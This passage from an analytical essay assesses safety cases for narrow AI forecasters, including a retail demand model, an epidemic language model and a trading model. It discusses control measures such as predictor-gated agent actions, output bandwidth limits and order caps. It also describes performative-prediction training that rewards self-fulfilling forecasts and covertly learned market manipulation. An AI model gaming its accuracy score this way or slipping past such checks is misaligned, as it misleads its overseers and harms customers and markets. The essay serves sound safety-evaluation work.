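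2. **Ability:** without that knowledge, it can't break into a server or mislead the people who check it.
3. **Harm:** without those abilities, it can't cause the harms on the list.
4. **Stability:** all this stays true for as long as the system is in use.

If accurate demand forecasting required a model of most of the world, as the strong claim holds, that would undermine the knowledge premise. A forecaster as good as the best would contain much that its developer never chose to include, and the retailer would have to show that the dangerous facts were among the few things missing. Refuting the strong claim shows only that a narrow forecaster is possible, so the retailer would still need training records and test results to establish the premise for its own system.

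The premise is also easier to defend than the retailer's original claim that the forecaster models only demand. If the forecaster contains a fairly good model of influenza, that claim is false, but the safety case still holds because influenza isn't on the list of dangerous knowledge.

The practical claim also casts doubt on the knowledge premise, because the product may contain a general model even though the task didn't require one. The marginal claim mainly casts doubt on the stability premise, because each upgrade may add wider knowledge.

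Evidence for the ability premise has to cover what the system could learn or look up during use. The assessor should give the system the tools and documents it will have in service, briefly retrain a copy, and try hard to make it perform the forbidden task. The assessor also has to look for methods that don't need the missing knowledge. For example, a short script that tries common passwords can break into a server without information about the network's layout.

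For the harm premise, the assessor lists the ways each harm could occur and checks that all of them require an ability the system lacks. This works reasonably well for sabotage and deception but fails for many ordinary harms. For example, a forecaster with no information about diabetes can still leave pharmacies without insulin by forecasting demand too low.

Aguirre wants any guarantee to include a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. That probability is harder to keep low when the argument depends on several premises. If the assessor is 95% sure of each of the four, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. If a premise is false, the argument no longer rules out harm, though harm may not follow. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on narrowness alone.

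### Broad knowledge without goals

Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, does not rely on the knowledge premise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system with a broad world model. The system generates causal theories to explain data and uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. Its designers intend it to have no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation, and its only possible action is to return a probability.

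A system trained on human writing might pick up the goals people express in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to prevent this by marking which training data are facts about the world and which are things people said. For example, if a union leader says that a strike will go ahead, the training data would record this as the leader's statement. The system would have to explain why the leader made it, and estimate separately whether the strike will happen. In the same way, it should treat a goal someone expresses as evidence about that person and not adopt it.

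If this works, safety doesn't require narrow knowledge. The retailer's argument also omits the system's goals, which matter as well as its knowledge. A chess program has information only about the board, but it chooses every move to win.

Restricting a predictor's knowledge is still useful because it limits what other people and programs can do with it. The same paper acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent someone from using the predictor inside an agent. A program could use it to estimate the probability that each of a thousand plans will succeed, then carry out the most promising one. A demand forecaster could only evaluate plans about things like stock and prices, whereas Scientist AI could evaluate plans about almost anything.

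The proposal's supporters want to use the predictor to restrain agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate program allows the installation only if those estimates meet preset safety thresholds. The predictions help determine what happens, even though the predictor has no goals.

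### Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose a shop's customers are equally likely to want 80 or 120 jars of honey in a given week, and the shop stocks exactly the number forecast, so it can't sell more than that.

| Forecast and stock | Sales if customers want 80 | Sales if customers want 120 | Average sales | Average error, judged by sales |
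|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 120 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 20 |

Forecasts of 60 and 80 both look perfect because the shop sells out every week. If the developer keeps rewarding the forecaster for accuracy in live use, training will push it towards low forecasts and empty shelves. This can happen even if the system has no representation of shelves or disappointed customers.

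Ordinary retraining can cause the same problem more slowly. Suppose each new forecast is the average of sales recorded while the previous one was in use. Starting from 100, the forecasts fall to 90, then 85, then 82.5, and approach 80. Each forecast looks reasonable given the latest sales records.

A sales forecaster could improve its score by modelling how its own forecasts affect stock. This would be a very small model of itself and would include nothing about being switched off. But it is a problem for the argument that specialised systems need no model of themselves, and it is enough to make the comparison with AlphaFold unreliable.

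The retailer can largely avoid the problem by forecasting what customers want instead of what they buy. The retailer needs data from weeks when the shelves stayed full, or from a few shops it deliberately overstocks, to do this. Scientist AI's designers address the same general problem with what *AI Safety* calls consequence-invariant training, which aims to keep a prediction's effects on the world from influencing how the system learns.

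### Misuse and failure in the system's own field

Keeping a system within one field doesn't help if the field is dangerous. Aguirre makes an exception for such fields in his own scheme, where an expert virology system would probably need stricter regulation even if it were narrow and passive. People can also use forecasters to do harm. Colluding retailers could use an accurate demand forecaster to work out how far they can raise the price of baby formula before parents stop buying it. The safety case therefore has to specify who may use the system and for what, because narrowness provides no evidence on either point.

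Restricting a forecaster's domain can make ordinary failures more likely. For example, a forecaster with no information about a port closure will keep expecting deliveries. Removing inputs may reduce the risk of sabotage, which was probably small, but increase the risk of shortages. A good safety case would estimate both effects.

Testing alone seldom gives enough assurance against such failures. If none of 3,000 test orders is dangerous, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the rate of dangerous orders is below about one in 1,000 (a statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of tests). A retailer that places 3,000 orders a day could still place up to three dangerous ones daily. A separate program that rejects any order above a fixed size protects much better against overordering, because it works however wrong the forecast is. Preventing shortages also requires a minimum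 order, at least for essential products.

### How an approved system becomes broader

The retailer might add weather data in the spring, local events in the summer and a daily news summary by Christmas. Each upgrade is small and sensible. But if each has a 5% chance of bringing in knowledge that should be absent according to the safety case, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 upgrades will do so.

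EU law wouldn't necessarily require a new assessment. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule determines who has to document the model. It would be a very poor test of whether the model's knowledge has changed, because Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up on medical text with far less than a third of its original training.

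The best reply to this objection is to approve one version of the system, not the whole product. The safety case would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, the training data, the input columns and every program connected to the forecaster. Retraining on another month of the same columns might need only an automatic repeat of the main tests. Adding a new kind of input, a new data supplier or any text would suspend the approval until an assessor had re-examined the knowledge premise.

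### Verdict on a demand forecaster trained on simulations

Suppose the retailer's forecaster learned first from simulated series and then from the company's own sales, prices and holidays. It outputs quantiles for each product, and a separate program uses them to order stock within fixed limits.

The knowledge premise has good support here. The assessor can read the simulator's code and the list of columns, and neither contains any text, software or staff timetables. The sales records may reveal the influenza season or the dates when people get paid, but not how to write malicious software. The ability premise also holds, since the forecaster can't read documents or run programs, and the ordering program accepts only numbers within the permitted range. Those numbers could carry hidden information, but nothing that receives them would read it.

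The argument therefore succeeds for cyberattacks and deception, and the assessor should approve the forecaster on those two counts. For shortages and waste, approval should depend on the order limits and on an estimate of what customers wanted when shelves were empty. The retailer should also stop saying that the system models only demand. It can say that the system contains no information about the company's computers or staff, which is easier to prove and more relevant to safety.

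The verdict doesn't require the forecaster to be as accurate as any broader rival, so it doesn't settle the strong claim. But a large, lasting gap in accuracy would be a warning sign, because it would give the retailer a reason to add inputs.

Any text input, outside training data or general assistant would reopen the knowledge premise, and removing the order limits would reopen the harm premise. The retailer should also monitor two sets of figures:

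- **Forecast ranges.** Demand should fall within the forecaster's 80% range about 80% of the time. If the figure stays below 70% for a quarter, the process behind demand has probably changed, and the assessor should look again at the risk of shortages.
- **Errors and empty shelves.** If measured errors fall while more products sell out, the forecasts may be causing the low sales that they predict.

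### Verdict on an epidemic forecaster that reads policy text

Suppose a health agency uses a system like PandemicLLM, the language model that reads a weekly text about each US state and classifies the trend in hospital admissions into one of five categories.

The knowledge premise fails because the language model learned from text on many subjects, probably including some of the biology that an assessor would most want to exclude. Training it afterwards on epidemics doesn't remove that knowledge.

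A safety case based on limited output is more promising. A choice among five categories carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Forecasts for 50 states therefore carry at most 116 bits a week, roughly the content of 15 typed characters, so the system can't output detailed instructions for making a pathogen, whatever its weights contain. This protection depends on who controls the weights, because anyone who has them can remove the limit. Theft would add little risk with Llama 2, the model behind PandemicLLM, because Meta has already released the weights, but it would matter much more with a powerful private model.

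The forecasts could also change the epidemic. Suppose 12,000 people would need hospital care if nobody reacted, and public caution prevents one admission for every two forecast:

admissions = 12,000 − ½ × forecast

If the agency publishes a forecast of 12,000, only 6,000 people are admitted, and the forecast looks badly wrong. A forecast of 8,000 is the only one that would come true, but the forecast of 12,000 prevents more illness. Rewarding forecasters for live accuracy would therefore penalise a useful warning, and rewarding them for low admissions would encourage exaggeration. The agency should ask for forecasts under stated conditions, such as "if people behave as they did last week", and allow for any later change in behaviour when it scores them.

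The assessor should reject the claim that this system is safe because it covers only epidemics. The assessor could reasonably approve the system as one source of advice for officials, with the five-category output, documents from fixed official sources and tight control of the weights. If the agency wants a safety case based on narrow knowledge, its staff could turn the policy reports into numbers for a model like Mantis, though the forecasts would probably be less accurate when a new variant appears.

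Labeling a system's output as advice may not exempt the system from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the draft guidance that Mayer Brown describes, a system whose use is on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it only points a person to relevant data, but not if it makes a specific recommendation.

The approval would be reopened if the system gained free-text answers, web search or a more capable base model, or if there were evidence that officials no longer reviewed the forecasts, such as months in which they followed every one. The agency should also regularly add an irrelevant sentence to copies of the documents and rerun the forecasts. If the predicted category often changes, somebody who can edit those documents could manipulate the forecast.

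### Verdict on a language-model trading forecaster

Finally, suppose an investment firm gives a language model share prices and lets it search the news. The model estimates the probability that each share will rise within an hour, and a program trades on the estimates without waiting for a person. The firm describes the system as narrow because it forecasts only share prices.

The system is narrow only in the task the firm gave it. Its knowledge is general, so the knowledge premise fails. The ability premise is also doubtful, because the model can look up whatever it doesn't know, and each search query sends text to an outside computer. In Aguirre's scheme, the system would have strong generality and strong autonomy, and a model at expert level would also have strong intelligence. It would then need the strictest safety case he allows, including a shutdown mechanism that nobody can remove.

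Performative prediction is a particular danger here. Suppose the firm's purchases raise a share's price by 0.3% for an hour, and the firm then scores the forecast. A prediction that the share would rise looks correct even if the news had no bearing on the price. If the firm retrains the model on such results, the model may learn to favour thinly traded shares, where the firm's orders move the price most. The effect could resemble market manipulation, although nobody intended it.

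The assessor should reject the safety case, even if the firm promises to use the system only for finance. The firm could instead argue that the system is safe because its authority is limited. To support that case, it could replace live search with a fixed feed of articles, trade from a small account, and have a separate program enforce the limits. It would need to choose those limits carefully, because a cap on spending doesn't always cap the loss. When the price of a crude oil future fell below zero in April 2020, a trader who had bought one earlier could lose more than the purchase price.

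*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission counts a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. A firm that trains its own general-purpose model to manage clients' money could therefore have a provider's duties under the Act.

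The assessor could reconsider the rejection if the firm replaced the language model with a numerical network trained only on market data, or if it had a person make every trade, with enough time to check the forecasts first. If the assessor approves a version with limited authority, the firm should track its share of trading in each company's stock and what happens to prices after it stops buying. If prices regularly fall back, that would suggest the system has been predicting the effect of its own orders, and the firm should suspend trading until the assessor has reviewed the case.
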